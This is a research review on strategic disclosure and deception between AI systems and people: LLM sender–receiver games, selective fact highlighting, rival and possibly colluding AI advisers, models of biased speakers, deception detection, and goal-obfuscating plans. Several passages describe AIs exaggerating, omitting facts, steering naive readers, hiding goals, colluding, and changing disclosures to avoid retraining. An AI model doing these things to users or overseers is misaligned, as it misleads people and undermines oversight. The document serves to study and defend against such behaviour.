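Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to study messages that combine checkable facts with uncheckable claims. One language model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver. Each case has 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. The receiver loses points for each check and can make only a limited number. The sender loses points for each claim it makes and is penalised if a check exposes a false one. The receiver tries to estimate every attribute accurately, while the sender scores better if the receiver is accurate about some attributes and overestimates others.

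Mahmud and colleagues tested how much the evidence mattered by changing the rules for one pair of models, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check them, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about everything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. It also rejected more true claims when the evidence was weaker.

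So evidence helped the receiver, but the unravelling was incomplete, since the sender still left some information out. In the standard game, making a claim lowers the sender's payoff, so the sender may stay silent even when it has nothing to hide. The receiver therefore can't assume the worst about everything the sender leaves out.

Receivers also need to decide what is worth checking. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one of the five models tested that didn't reason before answering, judged the attributes about as accurately as the others. But it spent two to four times as much on checks and scored an average of −0.09 as a receiver, compared with 0.55 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Of the four reasoning models, the two that did best as senders did worst as receivers. When Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the most successful receivers had made each check, its checking costs fell by up to 18.7%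 without worsening its judgements. No people took part, and stronger models have since replaced all five.

### Choosing which true facts to show

Even when every fact is checkable, a person may not have time to read them all. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an AI that selects a few true facts for a human to see. They assume the AI and the human share the same goal, so the difficulty comes from private information and limited attention, not conflict.

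The best selection of facts depends on how the human interprets it. A *naive* reader learns only from the facts shown, while a *sophisticated* reader knows the AI's rule for choosing facts and also learns from the choice. Suppose a car comes with 0 or 1 spare keys and needs 0 or 9 hours of repairs, with all four combinations equally likely, and the AI can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the number of keys if the two numbers have an odd sum, and the repair time otherwise. A sophisticated reader can always work out both numbers. For example, if the AI shows "0 keys", the sum must be odd, so the car needs 9 hours of repairs.

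A naive reader who sees "0 keys" will guess 4.5 hours. This reader's average squared error is 10.25 under the clever rule, compared with 0.25 if the AI always showed the repair time. Guo and Spiess prove that the harm to naive readers can be arbitrarily large, and that a rule designed for naive readers can be far from the best one for sophisticated readers. They recommend designing for naive readers, partly because finding the best rule for sophisticated ones is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

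They tested the approach on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader estimated 44 characteristics of each home, including its price. The AI had the price but couldn't show it. Error was scaled so that a reader who saw no facts had an error of 1.

| Facts shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 chosen for each home | 0.160 |
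| All 43 | 0.236 |
| As many as helped (median 25) | 0.132 |

Showing all 43 facts was worse than showing ten well-chosen ones, because some facts pushed the naive reader's price estimate in the wrong direction. The AI knew the true price, so it could leave those facts out.

An AI with a stake in the sale could use the same method to leave out facts that lower the estimate, and everything it showed would still be true. Guo and Spiess suggest that highlighting may still work reasonably well when goals partly conflict, because the AI can't misstate facts. But the housing results suggest a naive reader would be easy to steer.

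### Rival advisers

A person can also consult several AIs with different biases. Collina and colleagues show that this can work as well as consulting one perfectly aligned AI if some weighted average of the advisers' utilities is close to the user's own. Formally, for every action a and state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where u is the user's utility, U₁ to U_k are the advisers' utilities, c is a constant, and the weights w₁ to w_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The number ε is the largest mismatch. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

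Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, and each AI's utility is the patient's health, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the three drugs, the average of the AIs' utilities is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel out and ε is zero. But if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average favours drugs over no drugs by 0.1, and competition can't remove this bias because all the advisers share it.

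In the basic model, each AI commits to a rule for conducting conversations, and the user knows the rules and responds to them perfectly. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, if such an adviser could lead the user to the best action.

To see why, suppose one adviser switches to the rule that an aligned adviser would use. The user then takes the best action, whichever adviser switched. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities can't rise. This average tracks the user's utility to within ε both before and after the switch. The user could therefore gain at most 2ε, so they must already be within 2ε of the best outcome.

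Collina and colleagues also prove a version of their result for users who honestly report their beliefs and make Boltzmann errors. This version adds error terms and assumptions. In another version, the user tests all the AIs and then relies only on the best one. The 2ε guarantee holds there even if an aligned adviser couldn't convey everything the user needs. The advisers in this model care about what the user does even if the user doesn't pick them.

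The guarantee depends on the advisers responding to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who ignores the defence says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor describes every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones as innocent, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit everyone in that group. The judge then averages 5/3 points, the same as they would get by convicting everyone without listening to either side. If the prosecutor took the defence's strategy into account, they would gain by exposing the guilty defendants it protects, and in equilibrium the judge gets the full 2 points. So a user may gain nothing from consulting two AIs with opposite biases if each company designs its AI as though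 it were the only adviser.

### Do real biases cancel out?

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models match people better than single models do. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 differently worded prompts and had each version rate films. The best weighted mixture predicted people's average ratings with 71% to 75% less error than the best single version, depending on how the weights were restricted. In a similar test on 1,000 ethical scenarios, the error fell by about 52%, but the "human" judgements came from the same model with another prompt. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual survey respondents better than any single model did.

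However, a simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. If the versions' errors had been independent, averaging should have done well, so the versions probably shared some biases. These tests also measured average error, but the basic guarantee depends on the largest error across all actions and states.

In separate simulations, up to six advisers competed for a user who relied on only one of them. The user's utility never fell below the level the theory guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually raised it significantly. But a program calculated the advisers' equilibrium strategies from tables of utilities, and nobody has shown that companies or language models would reach such an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games.

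### Rules the human could set

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists open problems of this kind. One is whether people who know that an AI is trying to deceive them can get it to reveal more, for instance by limiting the form of its messages.

The used-car example suggests two ways to do this. One is for the buyer to require the AI to treat all bad cars alike. If it recommended all of them, nobody would buy, so its best option would be to recommend only the good ones. But real cars differ in other ways, and the AI could get around the requirement by recommending, say, only the bad cars that are red.

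The buyer could also commit to buying only if a car is at least 90% likely to be good. The AI would then recommend every good car and one in 21 of the bad ones, and the buyer would be right about 97% of the time. This commitment is hard to keep because the buyer does better by buying a recommended car even when it is only 60% likely to be good. An AI that expects the buyer to give in has no reason to be more honest.

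UK AISI also asks what changes when people can retrain the AI in response to its messages. An AI that knows this may change what it reveals to avoid being modified, and tests would then be a poor guide to the rule it follows with real users. UK AISI also asks how to safely use a model known to be misaligned, what to reward when a forecast affects the outcome (as when a warning that a dealer will go bankrupt drives away its customers), and how strategic disclosure affects *debate*, in which AIs argue and a person judges between them.

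Rival advisers might also collude. Collina and colleagues' guarantee assumes each adviser chooses its rule on its own. UK AISI notes that AIs may be better than people at making binding commitments, for example by showing each other their code. The drug companies' AIs could then agree to hide a treatment that none of their sponsors sells, even if each would do better by breaking the agreement.

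## How should a listener read messages from someone who may have an agenda?

A buyer who can't check an AI's evidence or consult a rival adviser still has to interpret the AI's messages, which may be meant to mislead. What a speaker chooses to say depends on both the facts and the speaker's goals, so a listener with a reasonable idea of those goals can work backwards from the message to the facts.

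### Working backwards from a message

Frank and Goodman's 2012 *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) model expresses this reasoning in probabilities. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) sets out the standard version and then adds a speaker with an agenda.

The model starts with a *literal listener*, who takes every message at face value. On hearing a message u, this listener rules out each state of the world w in which u would be false, and keeps the relative odds of the others:

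L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the listener's prior probability for w, T(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

An *informative speaker* wants the literal listener to give the true state a high probability:

S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × ln L₀(w | u))

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to choosing words, where a higher α means fewer mistakes. Finally, a *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

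L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

Suppose a buyer thinks a car is equally likely to have four new tyres or only some new tyres. A friend who has seen the car says that some of the tyres are new. This is true in both cases, so a literal listener stays at 50%. But with α = 1, a friend who had seen four new tyres would say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time, while a friend who had seen only some new tyres could only say "some". The pragmatic listener puts the probability that only some are new at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. With α = 4, it is 94%. Grice's maxim of quantity also suggests that only some are new.

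This reasoning works because the friend wants the buyer to know the truth. To model a speaker with an agenda, Barnett and colleagues replace the speaker's utility with

U(u) = ln L₀(w | u) + β × ln L₀(w* | u),

where w* is what the speaker wants the listener to believe and β measures how strongly they want it. If β is zero, this is the informative speaker again. A false message makes the first term minus infinity, so this speaker may choose slanted evidence but never lies. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule as before, but to the biased speaker.

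### When favourable evidence lowers belief

Suppose half of all used cars are good, and an AI selling them can show two kinds of evidence. Strong evidence, such as a clean inspection report, exists for 80% of good cars and 20% of bad ones. Weak evidence, such as a full set of service stamps, exists for 60% of good cars and 50% of bad ones, whether or not the car also has a clean report. The AI shows the strongest evidence it has, and for this car it shows the stamps.

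If the buyer had come across the stamps without the AI's help, the probability that the car is good would rise slightly, to

0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

But an AI that shows its strongest item would show the stamps only if it had no clean report. That happens for 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of good cars and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of bad ones, so the probability falls to

0.12/(0.12 + 0.40) ≈ 0.23.

Psychologists call this drop the *weak evidence effect*. The buyer reasons as in the unravelling argument, but from a weak message instead of from silence. The AI still does better by showing the stamps than by showing nothing, which would lower the probability to 0.17.

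Even if the buyer is uncertain of the AI's policy, the stamps lower the buyer's belief as long as the buyer thinks an AI with both items would show the report more than about 26% of the time. A speaker with no conflicting goals can cause a related effect, known as faint praise. If a referee who knows James well mentions only his handwriting, readers will suspect there was nothing better to mention.

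### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their Stick Contest, five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long. Two contestants can see all five, and each shows one to a judge. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides the average length of the five is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows this. The contestants can't invent sticks, so they can mislead only by choosing which one to show.

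Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, and all lengths are whole inches. A judge who treats it as a random pick should put the probability that the average is above 5 inches at about 54%. A judge who is certain that it is the longest of the five should put it at about 3%, because no other stick can be longer than 6 inches. Even an 8-inch stick would slightly lower the second judge's estimate, from 46.7% before the contest to 46.5%.

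The 723 participants first said which of five example sticks each contestant would choose to show. Then, acting as judge, they saw one stick and gave their opinion on a slider where 50 was neutral. About 67% had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their answers averaged 34.7, so the evidence backfired. The other participants' answers averaged 50.1, so weak evidence hardly moved them.

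This is what the RSA model predicts. However, Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations but didn't manipulate them, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Inattention probably doesn't explain it, because both groups did about equally well on checks for consistent answers. All participants also answered the question about contestants first, which may have prompted them to think about motives.

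A rival theory is that people lower their belief whenever evidence falls short of some minimum standard, whoever presents it. This theory does not explain why the two groups differed, but it fitted the judgements almost as well overall. The best version of the RSA model scored −16.4 and the best version of the rival scored −13.3 (lower is better), with standard errors of about 9. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence for the RSA model than the model's overall fit.

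### When the listener doesn't know the motive

The judges in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant wanted. Someone using an AI often doesn't know whether it has an agenda, but they can infer its motive and the facts together. Suppose the buyer thinks the AI is equally likely to be a seller or a neutral inspector. The seller shows its strongest piece of evidence, while the inspector picks one of the two kinds of evidence at random and shows it if it exists.

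If the AI shows the stamps, the probability that the car is good is

(0.12 + 0.30)/(0.12 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.39,

which lies between the seller's 0.23 and the inspector's 0.55. The buyer's probability that the AI is a seller hardly changes, from 50% to 49%. If the AI shows the clean report, the probability that the car is good rises to 0.80, but the probability that the AI is a seller also rises, to 67%.

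A seller that wants the buyer's trust may hold back its best evidence. Researchers call this the *strong evidence effect*. Some participants in the Stick Contest gave similar reasons for not leading with the longest stick, such as wanting to gain trust. If sellers do this, a buyer who treats weak evidence as the best available will be too pessimistic.

### Spotting an uncooperative partner

A longer conversation gives the listener more evidence about the speaker's motive. *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (Sicilia, Healy and colleagues, 2022) studied this with an AI listener and a human deceiver. In the game GuessWhat?!, both players see the same picture, but only one knows which object in it is the target. The other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it.

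Sicilia and colleagues asked people to mislead an AI questioner that had learned only from cooperative games, and collected 3,746 dialogues. The AI found the target in 19% of them, while comparable programs with cooperative partners succeed 52.3% of the time.

The deceivers described three main strategies. Some gave the same answer to every question, and in 19% of the dialogues all the answers were identical. Others worked out the true answer and said the opposite. A questioner who notices this learns as much as from the truth, as with an adviser's constant exaggeration. The third strategy was to choose a different object and answer as if it were the target. This is probably the hardest to detect, because an honest partner with that target would give the same answers.

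Sicilia and colleagues found that a questioner doesn't need trick questions to catch a deceiver. They trained programs on simulated games in which some partners imitated the human deceivers. After five questions, each program had to name the target and decide whether its partner had cooperated. Programs rewarded only for finding the target also learned to spot deceivers far better than chance, and better than programs without this training. Programs rewarded only for spotting deceivers did little better than chance at finding the target when deceivers were common.

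Sicilia and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Good questions lead to the target when a partner is honest but not when the partner is deceptive, so better questions make the two kinds of conversation easier to tell apart. The theorem assumes that a deceiver does about the same amount of harm whatever the questioner asks, which was roughly true in the experiment. It also suggests that deceivers who do more harm are easier to spot. By the same reasoning, an AI that told the truth about everything except the gearbox would be hard to catch.

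### Evasive answers

A person can mislead without saying anything false. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) studies cross-examinations from three American trials, treating the questioning lawyer and the witness as having opposite goals. In one exchange, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state ever had. A listener who followed Grice's principle and assumed he was being cooperative would conclude that no court had either. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, the witness mentioned a case in which his testimony would have supported a line of evidence that was rejected.

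Zheng and colleagues score each answer by what it commits the witness to. An answer starts at 1 if the commitment helps the witness's side, 0.5 if it is neutral, −0.5 if the answer doesn't address the question, and −1 if the commitment does harm. They then adjust the score for relevance, clarity, apparent truthfulness and consistency with earlier answers. Being unclear or indirect reduces both the gain from a helpful claim and the loss from a harmful admission, so a witness has a reason to be vague when the facts hurt their side.

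They then compared language models' judgements with people's. Most models were limited in their ability to tell how an answer helped or hurt the witness. Larger models agreed with people more, but models trained to reason often did worse, especially at recognising answers that hurt the witness. In one example, a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report, and she replied that a colleague had once "corrected" one. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the reply as a deflection but judged that it hurt her, when it actually helped her avoid the charge. GPT-4o is well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

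*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception. According to one theory, they assume by default that others are telling the truth.

### When one side models the other more deeply

A listener can work backwards from a message only if they can imagine why the speaker might have sent it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a listener can't imagine such a reason.

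An agent's *depth of mentalising* is how many levels of nested beliefs it can represent. In Alon and colleagues' numbering, an agent at level −1 reacts to events and has no mental model of anyone. An agent at level 0 assumes others are at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes others are at level 0, and so on.

A level-0 agent only considers explanations in which others have no model of it. It therefore can't correctly infer the aims of a level-1 agent, which predicts the level-0 agent's conclusions and acts to change them. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between explanations the agent already has, so the probability of the true explanation stays at zero. The level-0 agent can't simply add the true explanation, because that explanation includes a complete model of the level-0 agent, which would then have to contain a model of itself.

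Equilibrium models such as Crawford and Sobel's avoid this problem by assuming that each party's policy is already the best response to the other's.

### Faking a preference

Sometimes the person is the deeper reasoner, and the system learning from their choices is the shallower one. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models this with a buyer and a seller. The buyer's preferences are private, and the two have conflicting goals because the seller wants a high price.

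The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, infers the buyer's tastes by inverse reinforcement learning, and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two walking costs and the two prices.

This version simplifies the original by assuming that the buyer never makes mistakes. The seller at first thinks every division of the 10 points between the fruits is equally likely. The buyer values the apple at 7 and the orange at 3, and loses 6 points by walking to the apple or 4 by walking to the orange. A buyer who ignores the seller would take the apple. The seller would then conclude that the apple is worth at least 6 to the buyer, and would earn the most on average by pricing it at 6.5. If the buyer takes the orange instead, the seller concludes that the apple is worth at most 6 and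 prices it at 4.

| First choice | Points from first choice | Later price of apple | Points from buying apple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Orange | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A buyer who takes the orange first loses 2 points but saves 2.5 on the apple. Similarly, someone who knows an online shop sets prices based on their browsing could click on things they don't want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the human has no reason to fake a preference.

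A more sceptical seller expects this trick. In the simplified version, buyers who value the apple between 6 and 7.25 do better by taking the orange first, so the seller raises the apple's price after an orange choice from 4 to about 4.3. Only buyers who value the apple at 7.25 or more now take it first, so the seller also raises the price after an apple choice, from 6.5 to 7.25. Buyers who reveal their preference honestly pay more because others fake theirs.

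In the original simulations, buyers and sellers each aimed only to earn as much as possible. Buyers who modelled the seller made choices that revealed less about their preferences, and sceptical sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore those choices.

An AI could also have the advantage. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, and their simulations include a buyer that reasons at level 3.

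### Noticing that something doesn't fit

An agent that can't work out what an agent that reasons more deeply is doing may still notice that the other agent's behaviour is odd. Alon, Barnby and colleagues used this idea to build *aleph-IPOMDP*, a defence that adds an alarm and a fallback policy to the I-POMDP.

The first test was a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Both players gain from agreeing but disagree about the shares, and only the sender knows what kind of sender it is.

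A level-0 receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers when the receiver rejects them, but one insists on keeping at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. Rejecting low offers leads these two to offer more but has no such effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

A level-1 sender exploits this by starting with a fairly generous offer, which makes it look random, and then cutting its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them. It can't detect the trick using Bayes' rule, because a random sender is exactly as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence of twelve offers.

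The defence has four steps:

1. The receiver simulates how each kind of sender on its list would behave, and checks whether the actual offers are typical of it. A random sender rarely repeats itself much, so twelve identical offers are suspicious even though no other sequence is more likely. To measure repetition, the receiver compresses the list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks more than it should.
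2. The receiver checks whether its total winnings are within the range it would expect from each kind of sender.
3. It permanently rules out any kind that fails either check. If none are left, it stops using its model of the sender.
4. It then rejects every remaining offer, even though this costs it money too.

The last step deters a deeper sender because the sender can predict it. To avoid setting off the alarm, the sender has to vary its offers and give the receiver more. With one choice of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but gained less from doing so.

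In the second game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and only the row player can know which. In each of 12 rounds, the row player picks a row while the column player picks a column, and neither learns the payoffs until the end. The first table shows how many points the column player loses to the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
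| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, the left and middle columns change places, and so do the two numbers on the right.

When the first table applies, a simple row player picks the top row, so a level-0 column player infers which table it is and picks the middle column, losing nothing. A level-1 row player bluffs by picking the bottom row, as if the second table applied. The level-0 column player then picks the left column and loses 4 points. But a level-2 column player recognizes the bluff, picks the right column and wins 2 points a round. The row player can't model such an opponent, so it treats these choices as mistakes and continues to bluff.

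With the defence, the row player notices that the column player's choices don't fit its model. It switches to *minimax*, choosing the action with the best worst case. Here, that is the top row, where it can't lose points. The column player's best response is the middle column, and both players score 0. In this game, the defence protects a deceiver from a more skilled one and makes it play honestly.

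Both games are simulations in which the defending agent has a short, exact list of the opponents it expects. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar monitor could check a language model's output for signs of manipulation, but they didn't test one.

### The cost of suspicion

Stricter settings make the alarm harder to evade, but they also cause more false alarms. In the ultimatum game, receivers with strict settings mistook genuinely random senders for deceivers and rejected offers they should have accepted. Strict settings could also hurt receivers facing real deceivers. Against the level-1 sender that insisted on keeping only 10%, some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half compared with having no defence. The alarm can also go off when the receiver earns more than expected, so unusual generosity can end cooperation.

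False alarms matter most when deceivers are rare. Suppose 5% of partners are deceptive, and an alarm flags 80% of deceptive partners and 10% of honest ones. About 70% of the flagged partners will then be honest. If the listener rejects everything flagged partners offer from then on, it loses all the gains from working with them.

Reasoning more deeply can make the problem worse. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who waves at a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see them. Deeper reasoning can lead the person to conclude that the friend ignored them on purpose, or even followed them there to upset them.

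In these models, an agent assumes that others reason exactly one level below it, so an agent that reasons deeply may have no simple explanation for their behaviour. In the ultimatum game, agents that reasoned too deeply mistook sincere senders for deceptive ones, overreacted and earned less. Alon (2026) brings these results together in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*. The ability to model other minds makes deception possible, but too much of it leads to behaviour resembling paranoia.

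A buyer can make the same mistake. If the AI is a neutral inspector and the buyer treats it as a seller, the service stamps lower the buyer's estimate to 0.23 when it should be 0.55, and the buyer may turn down a car worth buying.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues propose some remedies. An agent could consider partners at every level below its own, so that it doesn't overlook simple explanations. The alarm could measure how well a partner's behaviour fits each explanation, instead of only whether it fits, so that the agent could respond more mildly when the evidence is weak. If the players can talk, the receiver could give a warning before ending cooperation, so that a deceptive sender has a chance to change its behaviour.

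## How does a planner choose between showing and hiding its intentions?

Actions can inform an observer just as words can. A builder who places a block where only one design needs it shows a partner which design the builder has in mind, and a driver can take a detour to mislead someone who is following. The agent's goal is the private information in both cases. Whether the agent gains by revealing it depends on whether the observer will help or interfere, so similar planning methods apply to shared and conflicting goals.

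### What an observer can work out

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, put both cases into one framework, the *controlled-observability planning problem*. It has four parts:

1. A description of the task, which lists the facts that can be true or false, the starting state, and the conditions and effects of each action.
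2. A set of candidate goals, one of which is the agent's true goal.
3. A set of observations that the observer can receive.
4. An observation function, which assigns one observation to each pair of an action and the state it leads to.

Many pairs can share an observation. A motion sensor in a corridor, for example, gives the same signal whichever way someone walks.

The observer knows all of this except which goal is the true one. Their belief is the set of states the world could be in, without probabilities. When an observation o arrives, the observer considers every action possible in every state in the old set, and keeps the resulting states that would have produced o:

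new belief = {s′ : some action a leads from a state in the old belief to s′, and O(a, s′) = o},

where O is the observation function.

A plan that achieves the true goal is *k-ambiguous* if the observer's final belief leaves at least k candidate goals possible, and *j-legible* if it leaves at most j.

### A chair or a table

Suppose a robot can build a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a surface and legs. An observer detects which type of part the robot is holding. If the robot attaches every part it picks up, starting with the seat or the back reveals that it is building a chair, while starting with the legs leaves both goals possible.

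Picking up the legs first hides the goal only until the robot picks up the seat. Kulkarni and colleagues judge plans offline, by what the observer believes after receiving every observation. By that standard, the chair-building plan is 1-legible whatever order the robot picks up the parts in. To keep the goal hidden to the end, the robot needs extra actions. If it can put parts back unnoticed, it can also pick up the table's surface. The observer will then have detected a seat, a back, legs and a surface, which fits either a chair or a table.

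An agent may also be able to change what the observer notices. In a demonstration with a physical robot, the robot's goal was to add sugar to a cup, and the decoy was salt. To hide its goal, the robot asked the human to stir, which distracted them, and then poured sugar from an unlabelled container. The human noticed only that it had added an ingredient. To show its goal, the robot asked the human to pass the labelled sugar, which got their attention. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such plans, but it didn't measure what people concluded from them.

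If the observer already knows the goal, the agent can still hide or reveal its next step. It hides the step by choosing a plan whose observations also fit several quite different plans, and reveals it by choosing one whose observations fit only similar plans. One measure of difference is the share of actions that two plans don't have in common. For example, if two plans use five distinct actions between them and share two, they differ by 0.6.

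### One search for both purposes

The same search algorithm finds both k-ambiguous and j-legible plans. It tries actions from the starting state, updates the observer's belief after each one, and continues from whichever option looks closest to success. The two searches differ only in the goal test, which determines when the search stops, and the heuristic, which estimates how far away success is. With n candidate goals, these are as follows.

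| | k-ambiguous plan | j-legible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent has achieved its goal and | the belief also allows k − 1 decoy goals | the belief rules out at least n − j goals |
| Estimated distance to success | distance to the true goal + distance from the belief to the decoys | distance to the true goal + distance from the belief to j − 1 other goals − distance from the belief to the remaining n − j |

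The minus sign steers the search towards actions that make the unwanted goals look further away.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. A task with F facts has up to 2^F states, and an observer's belief can be any set of those states. Three facts give 8 states and 256 possible sets. The smallest block-stacking task in the experiments had 26 facts, which allow about 67 million states and far more possible sets.

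The algorithm has to repeat its search, tracking larger and larger groups of states, to guarantee that it finds a plan if one exists. Kulkarni and colleagues ran only the first round, so they gave up this guarantee, but they still solved most of their planning problems.

The method was tested on 35 problems from three standard planning domains, with five candidate goals each. Obfuscated plans had to leave all five goals possible, while legible plans could leave at most three. The table shows averages.

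| Domain | Obfuscated: steps | Obfuscated: search time | Legible: steps | Legible: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9.33 | 32 s | 6.90 | 204 s |
| Storage | 7.83 | 38 s | 5.27 | 14 s |
| Moving objects between rooms | 6.88 | 56 s | 6.75 | 383 s |

Obfuscated plans were longer because they included actions that only wasted time. Legible plans were often harder to find, and four problems had none. A legible plan can also require extra actions. In one block-stacking example, the shortest plan took six actions, a legible plan took eight and an obfuscated one took twelve.

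### When a friend and an adversary are both watching

A footballer may need to signal to a teammate while misleading an opponent. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) extended the framework to such cases. Both observers lack the same information, but only one has goals that conflict with the planner's.

In their example, factories A and B each have two packages, and a truck delivers two of the four. The adversary can't tell the packages apart, so it is left with all six possible pairs whatever the truck loads. The friend can tell which factory a package came from. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair the truck has.

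Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its *goal difference*:

(goals the adversary thinks possible − goals the friend thinks possible)/(n − 1)

The plan with one package from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and the plan with both from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum. The truck's planner can give the two observers different information only because they detect different things and it knows what each can detect.

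One method is an integer program that represents every action, state and belief at each time step with binary variables, and finds the plan with the largest goal difference for a given number of steps. The other method adapts the earlier search to look for any plan that leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j.

On three simple domains, the integer program found plans with a higher goal difference, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. Both did better than a planner that ignored the observers. The integer program couldn't handle three more complex domains, where the search achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36 but ran out of time on 7 of the 90 problems. With five candidate goals, a score of 0.25 means the adversary was left with just one more possible goal than the friend. The search still did better than planning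 for only one of the observers.

If all goals start out equally likely, the adversary has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true one, and the friend has at least a 1/j chance. But an adversary who already thinks one goal is 90% likely may still think so after watching an ambiguous plan.

### When the observer suspects a trick

These guarantees also assume that the observer can't run the planner. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe an adversary who can. The adversary enters each candidate goal as the true one and checks which input reproduces the observations, which can reveal the goal even if the plan looked ambiguous.

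The remedy is to randomise. The robot picks k goals at random, including the true one, and gives the planner one of them, also chosen at random, as if it were the true goal. It then carries out a plan that achieves its real goal but produces the same observations as the planner's answer. An adversary who reruns the planner can at best recover the randomly chosen goal, which is the true one with probability 1/k.

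Randomising hides which goal the robot has, but pointless actions may still reveal that it is hiding something. An observer who reasons about the robot's motives could draw that conclusion, but the observer in this framework can't, because their beliefs are only about states of the world.

Obfuscation leaves several goals plausible, while deception makes a wrong goal look more likely than the true one. To deceive, a planner needs a model of how the observer draws conclusions. Many planners assume that the observer expects efficient routes and judges each destination by

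P(destination) ∝ prior probability × exp(−steps wasted if the agent is going there).

Suppose an observer thinks a truck carrying cash is equally likely to be going to a depot or a bank. If the truck's route so far has added two steps to the shortest trip to the depot and none to the shortest trip to the bank, the observer gives the depot a probability of e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²), or about 12%. If the truck is really going to the depot, it has deceived the observer. When the observer can see every move, the deception usually fails before the truck arrives, because the depot becomes the more likely destination as the truck gets close to it.

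Planners still commonly assume a passive observer who expects optimal paths. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) makes this assumption, although it lets groups of agents replan their deceptive routes as they go. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which considers robots watched by several observers, describes one method in which the robot heads for a decoy until a last turning point and then for the real goal. This method will soon stop deceiving an observer who sees it every day.

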